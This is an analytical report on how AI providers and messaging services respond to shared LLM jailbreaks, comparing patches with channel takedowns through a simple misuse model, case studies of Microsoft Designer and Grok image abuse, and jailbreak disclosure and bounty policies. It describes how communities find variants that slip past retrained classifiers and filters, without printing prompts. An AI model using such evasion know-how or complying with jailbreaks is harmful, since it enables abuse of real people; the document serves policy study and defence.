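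A jailbreak that gets past a strong classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that broke up and disguised text. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Patches can therefore make a model less useful to attackers even when they do not block every jailbreak. The difference between the two scores suggests, though, that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

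### What legitimate users give up

The easiest way to catch more variations of a jailbreak is to block anything that looks somewhat like one. Anthropic's classifier has a "safety margin", meaning that it blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak has to get much further before it reaches anything dangerous. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

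The margin affects people who do ordinary security work. Anthropic says Fable 5 often blocks activities that are mostly defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. The company also aims to block penetration testing, a standard professional service, until it has better ways to recognise legitimate testers. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so users may still get an answer.

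Retraining had a similar drawback in biology. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retraining that cut the jailbreak success rate to 0.53% also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most people rarely ask a chatbot such questions, so a low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a high one for biologists. Anthropic believes adding more harmless biology to the training data would help.

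A drawback of monitoring is that a provider has to keep conversations in order to search them. Someone may send hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one will work, and each can look unremarkable by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gave this as one reason for keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, starting on 9 June 2026. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their conversations, but changed nothing for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations the company already kept.

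By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations, and the company deleted them after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. Many organisations still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found it hard to use the models under their privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use.

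Anthropic relented less than three months later, when it released Fable 5.1. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company claims this is as private as keeping no data, while still letting the company act against malicious use. In August, OpenAI had announced a system with the same purpose.

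Anthropic planned to introduce the new storage in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any retention, which presumably made it harder for the company to spot jailbreaks that appear only across many of their requests. Anthropic had also said that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers and was hard to detect without monitoring, so the gap in the records may matter especially for these customers.

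### Variations a patch misses

The block rate of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies to the specific technique in the Amazon report. It does not measure how often the classifier blocks other methods based on the same idea. Experiments by Peng's and Piet's teams suggest that a patch becomes less effective as jailbreaks differ more from the training examples.

A community that shares jailbreaks can search for these gaps far more widely than one person can. After a patch, hundreds of members can each try a small change, and if one works, everyone has a new version. The provider has to block every working version without blocking too many legitimate requests. CNAS observes that this leads defenders to overcorrect.

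Repeated patches still help because they force people to keep looking for new versions of the jailbreak, and those who only copy instructions have to wait until someone posts one. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to get around retrained classifiers entirely and require a different kind of defence.

### Other companies' models

A patch protects only the models of the provider that makes it, but the same types of jailbreak can work on other providers' models. Peng and colleagues tried their six types on models from three companies before the repair, and 17 of the 18 combinations had some success. The exact prompts differed because some methods adapt them to the model.

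Members of a jailbreak channel can test a new idea on every major chatbot within minutes of reading it. If one company has already patched it, they can use another company's model. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that widely known universal jailbreaks could still get past the refusals of most models that lacked the kind of classifiers it was introducing. When several models can do a task equally well, the provider with the weakest safeguards largely determines how useful a shared jailbreak remains.

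Sharing can also help other providers, who can test the jailbreak on their own models and train against it before many of their users try it. If a company learns of a jailbreak privately and patches only its own model, the other providers get no warning.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can train a new version to resist a jailbreak, but it cannot patch the copies that people have already downloaded. The fix applies only where someone installs the new version, and people who want to use the jailbreak have a reason to keep the old one.

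The same problem would arise if someone stole the files of a hosted model. Anthropic says it guards these files closely partly because a thief could run the model elsewhere without the company's monitoring or other safeguards.

A company that hosts an open-weight model could block new jailbreaks for its own customers with the method Peng and colleagues tested. Two of the three models they defended were open-weight, as was the classifier they retrained, Meta's Llama Guard 2.

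However, the company would need to keep retraining the classifier. Piet and colleagues tested PromptGuard, another detector that Meta offers for download, without retraining it. It missed about 13% of their jailbreaks, even when allowed to flag one harmless request in 100. Their own detector, which they retrained weekly, missed 0.2% at the same setting. Part of the gap arose because they had trained their detector on the same kind of data they used in the test. A small company that installs a free detector and never updates it would probably get much less protection than the leading providers give their hosted models. A person who runs the model privately can leave the detector out.

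## Why the two responses run at different speeds

A takedown removes one copy of a set of jailbreak instructions, or all the copies in one channel. A patch to a model makes every copy less effective at once, including saved copies and those in private groups, but only on that model. A messaging service can delete a channel as soon as it decides to, while a model provider usually needs days to build and test a patch. Which response prevents more misuse depends mostly on when each one happens.

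### A simple model

The number of successful misuses on one day is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Adding up the days gives the total:

successful misuses = attempts per day × chance of success, summed over all days

A takedown lowers the number of attempts, because fewer people can find the instructions. A patch lowers the chance of success.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 channels share the same jailbreak, each channel's members make 100 attempts a day, and half the attempts succeed. That makes 500 successes a day, or 15,000 over 30 days if nobody responds.

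Suppose the messaging service removes six of the channels at the end of day 5, and half of their users continue elsewhere. Attempts fall from 1,000 a day to 700, with 400 from the remaining channels and 300 from the displaced users. Suppose instead that the AI provider issues a patch at the end of day 14. Attempts stay at 1,000 a day, but only 5% now succeed.

| Response | Successes per day | Total over 30 days |
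|---|---|---|
| None | 500 throughout | 15,000 |
| Takedown on day 5 | 500 for 5 days, then 350 | 11,250 |
| Patch on day 14 | 500 for 14 days, then 50 | 7,800 |
| Takedown and patch | 500 for 5 days, 350 for 9 days, then 35 | 6,210 |
| Patch, with new variants from day 21 | 500 for 14 days, 50 for 7 days, then 300 | 10,050 |
| Takedown and patch, with new variants from day 21 | 500 for 5 days, 350 for 9 days, 35 for 7 days, then 210 | 7,785 |

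The patch prevents 7,200 misuses and the takedown 3,750, even though the takedown comes nine days earlier. Together they prevent 8,790, which is less than the sum of the two, because the takedown prevents 150 misuses a day before the patch but only 15 a day afterwards, when the jailbreak has mostly stopped working. The takedown is mainly useful for limiting the damage while the provider is still working on the patch.

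The patch is much less effective if people find variants that still work. If these variants raise the success rate to 30% from day 21 onward, the patch alone allows 10,050 misuses, only 1,200 fewer than the takedown alone. Adding the takedown to the patch then prevents 2,265 more misuses, compared with 1,590 if no variants are found.

Each day of delay in the patch adds 450 misuses. A lasting patch results in a total of 10,950 misuses if it arrives at the end of day 21 and 11,400 if it arrives at the end of day 22, so it leads to less misuse than the takedown only if it arrives before about day 22. Anthropic's repairs often took between one and ten days in 2025. A provider that might need ten days would have to learn of the jailbreak by day 11 to be sure that its patch would lead to less misuse than the takedown.

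### Where the result is sensitive

The takedown's result depends heavily on how many users of the removed channels carry on elsewhere. If none did, the total would be 7,500, slightly better than with the patch on day 14, and if all did, the takedown would have no effect.

There is no good figure for how many members of jailbreak communities carry on after a takedown, but there is one from another field. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telegram removes channel known for sharing police leaks for doxxing and extortion* (2025) describes a channel with over 1 million members that disappeared in April 2025. Telegram denied removing it and suggested that its owner had deleted it, possibly after someone else gained access. The owners started a new channel, which had gained some 350,000 followers by October, about 35% of the original membership, before Telegram blocked it. If 35% of users had carried on in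 the example, instead of half, the takedown would have left 10,125 misuses.

That comparison is rough. Some of the 350,000 may have been new followers, and the channel had about six months to attract them, so fewer people had probably returned after the first 25 days. But unlike followers of a news channel, people who have saved a jailbreak don't need a channel to keep using it, so the share who keep making attempts could be higher than the share who join a replacement channel.

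The patch prevents less if people can take the jailbreak to another company's model. If half of the attempts after day 14 went to an unpatched model on which the jailbreak still succeeds half the time, there would be 275 successes a day instead of 50. The total would be 11,400, slightly more than with the takedown alone.

In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that a jailbreak the AI security company Mindgard had found for ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok, though Grok's images looked more stylised. Grok refused repeatedly when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard had a video of it working the previous weekend. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

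The model doesn't handle repeated attempts well, because it counts successes rather than people who succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. A 5% success rate is a serious nuisance for a scammer who needs hundreds of messages, but someone who wants a single image of a particular person may only need to spend an evening trying.

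### Microsoft Designer in January 2024

In a well-documented case involving sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, a flaw used by a jailbreak community was fixed quickly. People on 4chan and in a Telegram group were using Designer, Microsoft's free image generator, to make sexual images of celebrities.

Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* describes an analysis by Graphika, a company that studies social networks, which traced the images to 4chan in early January. Before the public noticed, users there had for weeks held daily competitions to find wordings that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. The images then moved to Telegram and from there to X. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page gives the Telegram group as the origin, but it was probably only the last stop before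 X.

The final stage was quick. According to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, the images spread widely on X on Wednesday 24 January, a day after reporters from the technology site 404 Media had seen them in the Telegram group. One post on X drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. X later temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name.

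Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining traction, according to Platformer. On Friday 26 January, it told 404 Media that it was investigating, and on Monday 29 January (the date given by the Columbia Journalism Review), it announced that it had added more protections. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* credits the site's own reporting with prompting the change.

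Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* quotes Microsoft as saying that its filters for explicit content had been running and that "we have found no evidence that they were bypassed so far". The company had been unable to reproduce the images with its own tools, and said it was strengthening its filters out of caution.

404 Media's findings suggest that Designer did have loopholes to fix. The site checked them after the update and confirmed that methods reported to work the week before no longer did. But Microsoft's statement could still be accurate in a narrow sense. A filter can run as its designers intended and still let a request through because it doesn't recognise it as sexual, and the company's records would then contain no sign of a bypass. Some of the images on X may also have come from a different generator. 404 Media described Designer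 as "at least one tool" that the group used, and the competitions on 4chan covered several. The evidence that people were misusing Designer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made each of the viral images.

It is less clear whether anyone soon found another way past Designer. People on 4chan were still requesting images of Swift on 30 January, a day after the announcement, but the requests do not show that anyone could fulfil them. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said the community treated new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Among people who enjoy the contest, a patch may increase the number of attempts even as it lowers the chance of success. The simple model leaves out this effect.

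### The Grok workarounds of January 2026

Two years later, Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media described a Telegram community that was looking for ways around Grok's limits. *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a Pixel Envy blog post about his article, explains that members look for workarounds in various AI products and use them mostly to harass and abuse women. Maiberg wrote that he had been following "this Telegram community for a couple of years now".

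The 2026 community may be the group behind the Swift images, but none of the accounts identifies it as such. Maiberg co-wrote the 2024 report with Samantha Cole, and it appeared about "a couple of years" before January 2026. Both the 2024 and 2026 accounts describe people on Telegram who make sexual images of real women without their consent. A 404 Media article from 2025 also refers to a Telegram channel that the site had covered before. However, a "community" can span several groups, and its members may have moved between them.

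If it is the same group, it either survived the publicity of 2024 and Telegram's mass removals of 2025, or lost its channel and re-formed. Members of the 2024 group joked that the attention might get it shut down. Platformer thought there was little chance of that, and it is not clear whether Telegram ever acted.

The Telegram community was a small part of what happened with Grok. Futurism, a technology news site, dates the start to 24 December 2025, when Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images. Between 28 and 31 December, it became a trend to ask Grok in public replies to undress women and girls in photographs. Musk first reacted on 2 January, with a laughing emoji.

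Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The two estimates agree fairly well, at about 160,000 and 200,000 sexualised images a day.

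People probably got most of these images without a jailbreak, by asking Grok for them in plain terms. The figures therefore don't measure what the Telegram community did, but they give some idea of how much harm a slow fix can allow. At the rate the newspaper estimated, each further day without a fix meant about 200,000 more images.

X introduced its fixes in stages. On 9 January, it restricted some image features to paying users, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*. On 14 January, it announced technical measures against editing images of real people, The Verge reported. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the eventual rule as a worldwide block on altered images of "real people in revealing clothing". By then, several governments had threatened action.

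The January filters seem to have worked against their specific target, the "undressing" of real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises an investigation that WIRED published in June 2026. Researchers told the magazine that the filters appeared to have reduced the practice, and users of Reddit and of deepfake forums had complained about the tighter moderation, which is decent evidence that they noticed a difference. But Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI had not demonstrated that its safeguards were effective.

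WIRED nevertheless found dozens of highly sexual images and videos of real women among several hundred public links on Grok's website, some of which had been shared on X only days before. Users had found other ways to phrase their requests. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French report on the same investigation, adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. This resembles the example in which variants restore part of the success rate, but nobody has published Grok's success rates from before and after January.

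The dates allow a rough comparison of the two repairs:

| Interval | Designer, 2024 | Grok, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First known spread to wide attention | About three weeks | A few days |
| Wide attention to first restriction | Hours | About 7 days, counting from Musk's first reaction |
| Wide attention to broader fix | About 5 days | About 12 days, counting from Musk's first reaction |
| Broader fix to reported workarounds | None reported, though requests continued the next day | About 5 months |

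The five months are an upper limit, because people had probably found workarounds well before WIRED looked for them. The figures also don't show that Microsoft's engineers were faster than xAI's, because blocking a set of keywords is a much smaller job than changing how a model edits photographs of people.

### What delays the provider

A provider can't start fixing a jailbreak until it knows about it, and secrecy can keep it from finding out for a long time. The "Anarchy" prompts of 2023, for instance, took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. In the invented example, a patch after 142 days would come nearly four months after the 30 days ended.

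Indicator quotes a member of the Telegram community who complained that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts, which would ruin it for everyone, and said that it "should be done in private groups". The complaint fits the model, since a person who wants the jailbreak to keep working benefits if others make fewer attempts that the provider can see.

Secrecy does not explain the delay with Designer, however. Anyone could read the competitions and the jailbreaks on 4chan, and the competitions ran for weeks before Microsoft is known to have reacted. Either nobody at the company was reading the forum or nobody acted on what they read. Microsoft also found no sign of a bypass in its own systems, which suggests that its monitoring would not have alerted the company either.

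Grok posted the images on X, where its owner could see them as easily as anyone else, so the delay seems to have had more to do with what the company wanted the product to do than with discovering the problem. Indicator relays a CNN report that Musk had expressed frustration about the restrictions on Grok's image and video features shortly before the trend began. Grok also permits some sexual content on purpose, so its filters have to distinguish a permitted image of an imaginary adult from a forbidden one of a real person, whereas a generator that refuses all nudity only has to recognise nudity. Experts had been telling The Verge since September 2025 that the company took a "whack-a-mole" approach to safety, and that repairing a system afterwards is harder than designing it with safety in mind.

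A product's design also affects how often people find flaws that need fixing. Pixel Envy argues that any image generator with a text box invites people to experiment, unlike a tool that can only remove objects from a photograph. Safeguards differ even among these generators. When WIRED tried the problematic prompts on Grok's competitors, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Gemini refused one and produced an image for another. A community that tries them all can choose the generator with the weakest safeguards.

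Some models will not be patched. In late February 2025, Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an open-weight model that generates video. A 404 Media article, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI bot on Telegram raises concerns over nonconsensual deepfake sexual exploitation*, reports that versions adapted for pornography began to appear on a model-sharing site about 24 hours later. Members of one Telegram channel had already been sharing sexual videos of real people, made with various apps. For anyone who switches to such a model, each attempt remains as likely to succeed for as long as they keep the files, and only the number of attempts can fall.

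### What delays the messaging service

A service may learn of a jailbreak channel as late as the provider does. After that, it usually spends the most time deciding whether the channel breaks a rule, because few of the services' rules mention jailbreaks.

The two Telegram communities should have been easier to judge than most. They shared sexual images of real people as well as instructions, and 404 Media notes that Telegram's terms technically forbid such images. A moderator could have removed the channels for the images without deciding anything about jailbreaks. 404 Media was able to follow such a community for about two years, which suggests that a clear rule is not enough without enforcement.

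The Swift images on X are another example. The post with 45 million views broke X's policy, but X took 17 hours to suspend the account for it. Platformer blamed the dismantling of X's trust and safety teams under Musk. Microsoft introduced its first keyword block within a few hours of the story gaining traction, so in this case the provider's first fix may have taken less time than the removal of a single post.

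The post also illustrates a kind of harm that the model leaves out. One successful jailbreak produced an image that people viewed tens of millions of times. A patch to Designer could prevent new images but not remove those already on X, and taking down the Telegram group would not have helped once the images had left it. For images, removing the output quickly can be more important than either response to the instructions.

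### What press attention does

Press coverage sped up both kinds of response in these cases. Microsoft changed Designer within days of 404 Media's report. In June 2026, WIRED asked xAI and X about the images on Grok's website. Neither company answered, but the images soon disappeared, and X took down posts that linked to them.

Such responses tend to cover only what the reporters found. WIRED had looked at several hundred public links, but most of what users create with Grok is private by default, so removing the images WIRED had asked about left the rest in place. A company can also fix the version of a jailbreak that a journalist describes and leave a close variant working.

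Coverage can also increase the number of attempts. As people discussed the Swift images, other accounts reposted them and new fakes appeared, and in some regions X listed "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publicity on day 10 doubles the attempts in the earlier example to 2,000 a day and leads to a lasting patch on day 14. The total is then 10,600 misuses. Without publicity, a patch on day 14 would have allowed 7,800, and a patch after day 20 would have allowed more than 10,600. Publicity therefore reduces misuse only if it speeds up the patch enough to offset the extra attempts.

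Most jailbreaks will never get this kind of attention. The Swift images involved one of the most famous people in the world and drew a comment from the White House. If a jailbreak is used to write scam emails, a newspaper would not recognise them as the work of a particular chatbot, and the Telegram group that shares the jailbreak may go unnoticed for as long as its members keep quiet. Repairs made within hours or days of a scandal are probably about as fast as can be expected, and a poor guide to the usual delay.

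## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and why many are posted instead

Most jailbreaks never make the news, so AI providers have to search their own records, pay someone to watch messaging channels, or wait for a finder to tell them. But most leading AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, and those that pay for jailbreaks require finders to keep quiet about what they found.

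### How a provider finds out

Anthropic's classifiers for stored conversations can detect jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. These firms can find jailbreaks that people post or advertise. A jailbreak that stays in a small encrypted group will usually appear only in the AI provider's records, where the provider will notice it only if a classifier recognises it.

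A report from the person who found a jailbreak can be useful because it can explain how the jailbreak works and which models it affects. Few companies ask for such reports. Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaking, and only three of them accepted reports of it.

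Google, one of the companies that gave reasons for refusing, explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense by the usual standards of software security, where a flaw is serious if it lets one person access another person's account or data. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot does not attack its other users, but may go on to harm people who have never used it.

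Providers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can also share information about jailbreaks with one another under an agreement the Forum arranged. Its members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. How much they use the agreement is not publicly known. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems for reporting AI flaws, found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors.

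### What each company accepts

The latest terms that could be found are mostly from 2026, though Google's date from October 2025.

| Company | Paid reports of jailbreaks | Unpaid reports | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biology, by application: up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | A form for universal biology jailbreaks; a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Paid: only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix. Cyber: yes, after agreeing on the timing |
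| OpenAI | Biology, by application: $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | No dedicated route known | No, unless OpenAI agrees |
| Google | None | Feedback buttons in its products | No specific terms known |
| xAI | None | An email address for problems with the model | No specific terms known |
| Meta | None | No dedicated route known | No specific terms known |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Accepted applicants get harmful biology questions to test and free access to a model protected by Anthropic's current classifiers. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made its biology programme ongoing. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without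 triggering moderation.

These programmes leave out most of the jailbreaks that people trade. Buyers of criminal chatbots mainly want help with scams and phishing, and a jailbreak that only helps write scam messages does not qualify for either reward. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for other kinds of abuse, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reported that jailbreaks are out of scope. Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme probably does not help either, because it concerns classifiers that are not meant to block fraud.

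### The case against the current system

The most detailed criticism is in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, including OpenAI. Both would benefit from better terms for outside testers, but they have first-hand experience of the current terms.

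They object that many companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address it gives for problems with its models. His report included screenshots of several very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Someone at xAI may have read the report and acted on it without answering, but a finder has no way of knowing that.

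Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record that a company knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this happened at xAI, and an understaffed safety team would also explain the company's silence.

They are also unhappy with the non-disclosure agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their biology programmes. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even a fixed one, or to describe the classifiers or the test questions. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 round were equally broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

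Neither agreement clearly allows a finder to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic has more freedom, because its terms let it share or publish participants' submissions for safety research and related purposes. It could therefore pass a jailbreak to OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum.

The third complaint is that the company judges how serious a jailbreak is, which affects the finder's reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak that defeats them. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Gleave reports that companies listen to FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of them, but still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix the problems.

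Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal biology jailbreaks and mentions no application or non-disclosure agreement. If that form is still open, it is a partial exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although Anthropic does not promise a reply or payment. The published terms of the two bounties mention only biology, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them as covering all four kinds of weapon. A jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI would qualify only if it also worked on the biology questions.

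Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks comes much closer to what they want. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better terms to pressure from the US government, which had restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. The timing makes this plausible, but the subject may also matter. Security professionals are used to publishing flaws after they are fixed, but a published method for getting biological weapons advice could still work on another company's model.

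### Google's reasons

In October 2025, Google started a dedicated reward programme for flaws in its AI products, paying up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that jailbreaks are out of scope because Google does not consider such a programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead. According to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), these buttons capture details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

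Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model, its version and how the person reporting accessed it, but the researchers found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. A reporting button in the product can record the rest automatically.

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, though, they could flag a particular answer but found no way to describe a method. The provider needs to know the method behind a universal jailbreak so that it can block it for every question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave received no acknowledgement and could not track what happened to their reports. A separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee action.

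The two sides also disagree about how long a fix takes. Google argues that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They are probably talking about different fixes. Retraining a model's refusals can take months, as Google implies, but a provider can often retrain a classifier within days. Because a report may allow a quick partial fix, providers have a good reason to accept it, even if a complete fix takes much longer.

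### What a finder can do with a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it confidentially, post it publicly, share it in a private group or sell it.

| Choice | Pay | Credit | Main drawback for the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid confidential report | Up to $35,000 or $50,000, if the company accepts it as universal | Very little, because the finding stays secret | The company may reject the report, and the finder has no appeal |
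| Public post | None | Public, often under a pseudonym | The provider may patch the jailbreak or ban the account |
| Private group | Usually none | Status among members | A member may leak it |
| Sale | Whatever buyers will pay | A seller's reputation | Buyers can repost it, and the seller may face legal trouble |

Pay probably matters most to people with the skill to win a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well. But jailbreaks earn less than the most serious software flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional software flaw, more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Piao and colleagues found in 2025 that nine companies paid more for AI flaws than for most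 ordinary flaws of similar severity, but none paid more for AI flaws than for the worst ordinary flaws.

Many people value credit more than an uncertain payment. A public post lets the finder show off at once and lets others confirm that the jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to publish on X instead of signing an agreement that could silence them indefinitely. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, most reactions on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were critical. One commenter was interested in the work but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask".

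People in jailbreak communities also have different motives. Some people on 4chan treated each new restriction on image generators as a challenge. A few accounts on Discord and Reddit kept refining jailbreaks for months in 2023, which suggests that their owners enjoyed the work or the standing it gave them. A bounty with a fixed set of biology questions may not appeal much to these people. Those who want a jailbreak for their own use have good reason to keep it in a private group, because reporting it would lead to a patch.

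Legal risk also discourages reporting. A finder has to get harmful answers to show that a jailbreak works, and this usually breaks the provider's rules. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but it may not protect someone testing for jailbreaks if the policy excludes jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that the company's rules on prohibited uses of AI make exceptions for educational and scientific work, among other purposes. A person who reports under their own name has to trust the company to interpret such an exception generously, and so has more to worry about than someone who posts under a pseudonym.

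Some people never weigh reporting a jailbreak against posting it because they don't know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems they compared allowed anonymous reports.

### The dispute over open sharing

People who favour publishing jailbreaks argue that it exposes weak safeguards a company would rather not discuss, warns other providers, and gives researchers material for building defences. FAR.AI's tests drew on ideas from papers, forums and chat servers, and much of the research on detecting jailbreaks relies on prompts that people posted openly. Experiments with classifiers have shown that even one example can help a provider block many similar jailbreaks.

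The argument against publishing is that it gives the method to people who could not have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. If the report is right, a steady supply of working jailbreaks on public sites would make that training easier. An attacker can also use a published jailbreak to collect a lot of dangerous information before the provider fixes it.

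Whether a public post does more harm than a private report depends partly on whether the provider acts on private reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people successfully use a posted jailbreak 500 times a day until the provider patches it ten days later, for a total of 5,000 misuses. If the finder reports it privately instead, only a small group that has discovered the same method uses it, 50 times a day. That adds up to at most 500 misuses if the provider acts on the report within ten days, but 7,100 if it ignores the report and notices the jailbreak only after 142 days.

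In this example, private reporting leads to less misuse on average unless the provider ignores more than about two-thirds of reports. This supports reporting privately to most companies, but perhaps not to one that hardly ever responds. However, the calculation treats every misuse as equally harmful. For a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon, ten days of public access could be unacceptable even if the provider would ignore a private report.

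Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise rather than complete openness, in which the general idea of a jailbreak is published after a fix, without the prompts or the harmful answers. This would give finders some credit and let the public see how often safeguards fail. But a skilled reader can sometimes rebuild a jailbreak from the idea, especially for a model whose provider has not yet fixed it.

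### What software security does differently

In software security, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company a limited time, often a few months, to fix it before publishing. Meanwhile, the finder can still warn others who are affected. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped arrange such disclosures since 1988, so a company cannot keep a flaw secret by ignoring the person who found it.

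For flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, unless there is a compelling security reason not to. The biology bounty has no such time limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in its own systems, encourages finders to report the same problem to other affected companies. Google says "we buy bugs, not silence", but requires finders to wait for a fix if they want a reward for an ordinary flaw.

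The comparison with software has limits. Engineers can check that a software patch has closed a particular hole, but patching a jailbreak makes it less likely to work, and people may find a new wording the next day. Longpre and colleagues note that AI models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, which makes it hard to decide when a flaw is fixed and the waiting period should end.

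When someone publishes a software flaw, users can protect themselves by installing the patch or switching off the affected feature. Chatbot users can do nothing comparable when someone publishes a jailbreak, because the provider controls the model, and the people a jailbreak might harm are often not users. For an open-weight model, no waiting period before publication would be long enough, because the downloaded copies stay unpatched.

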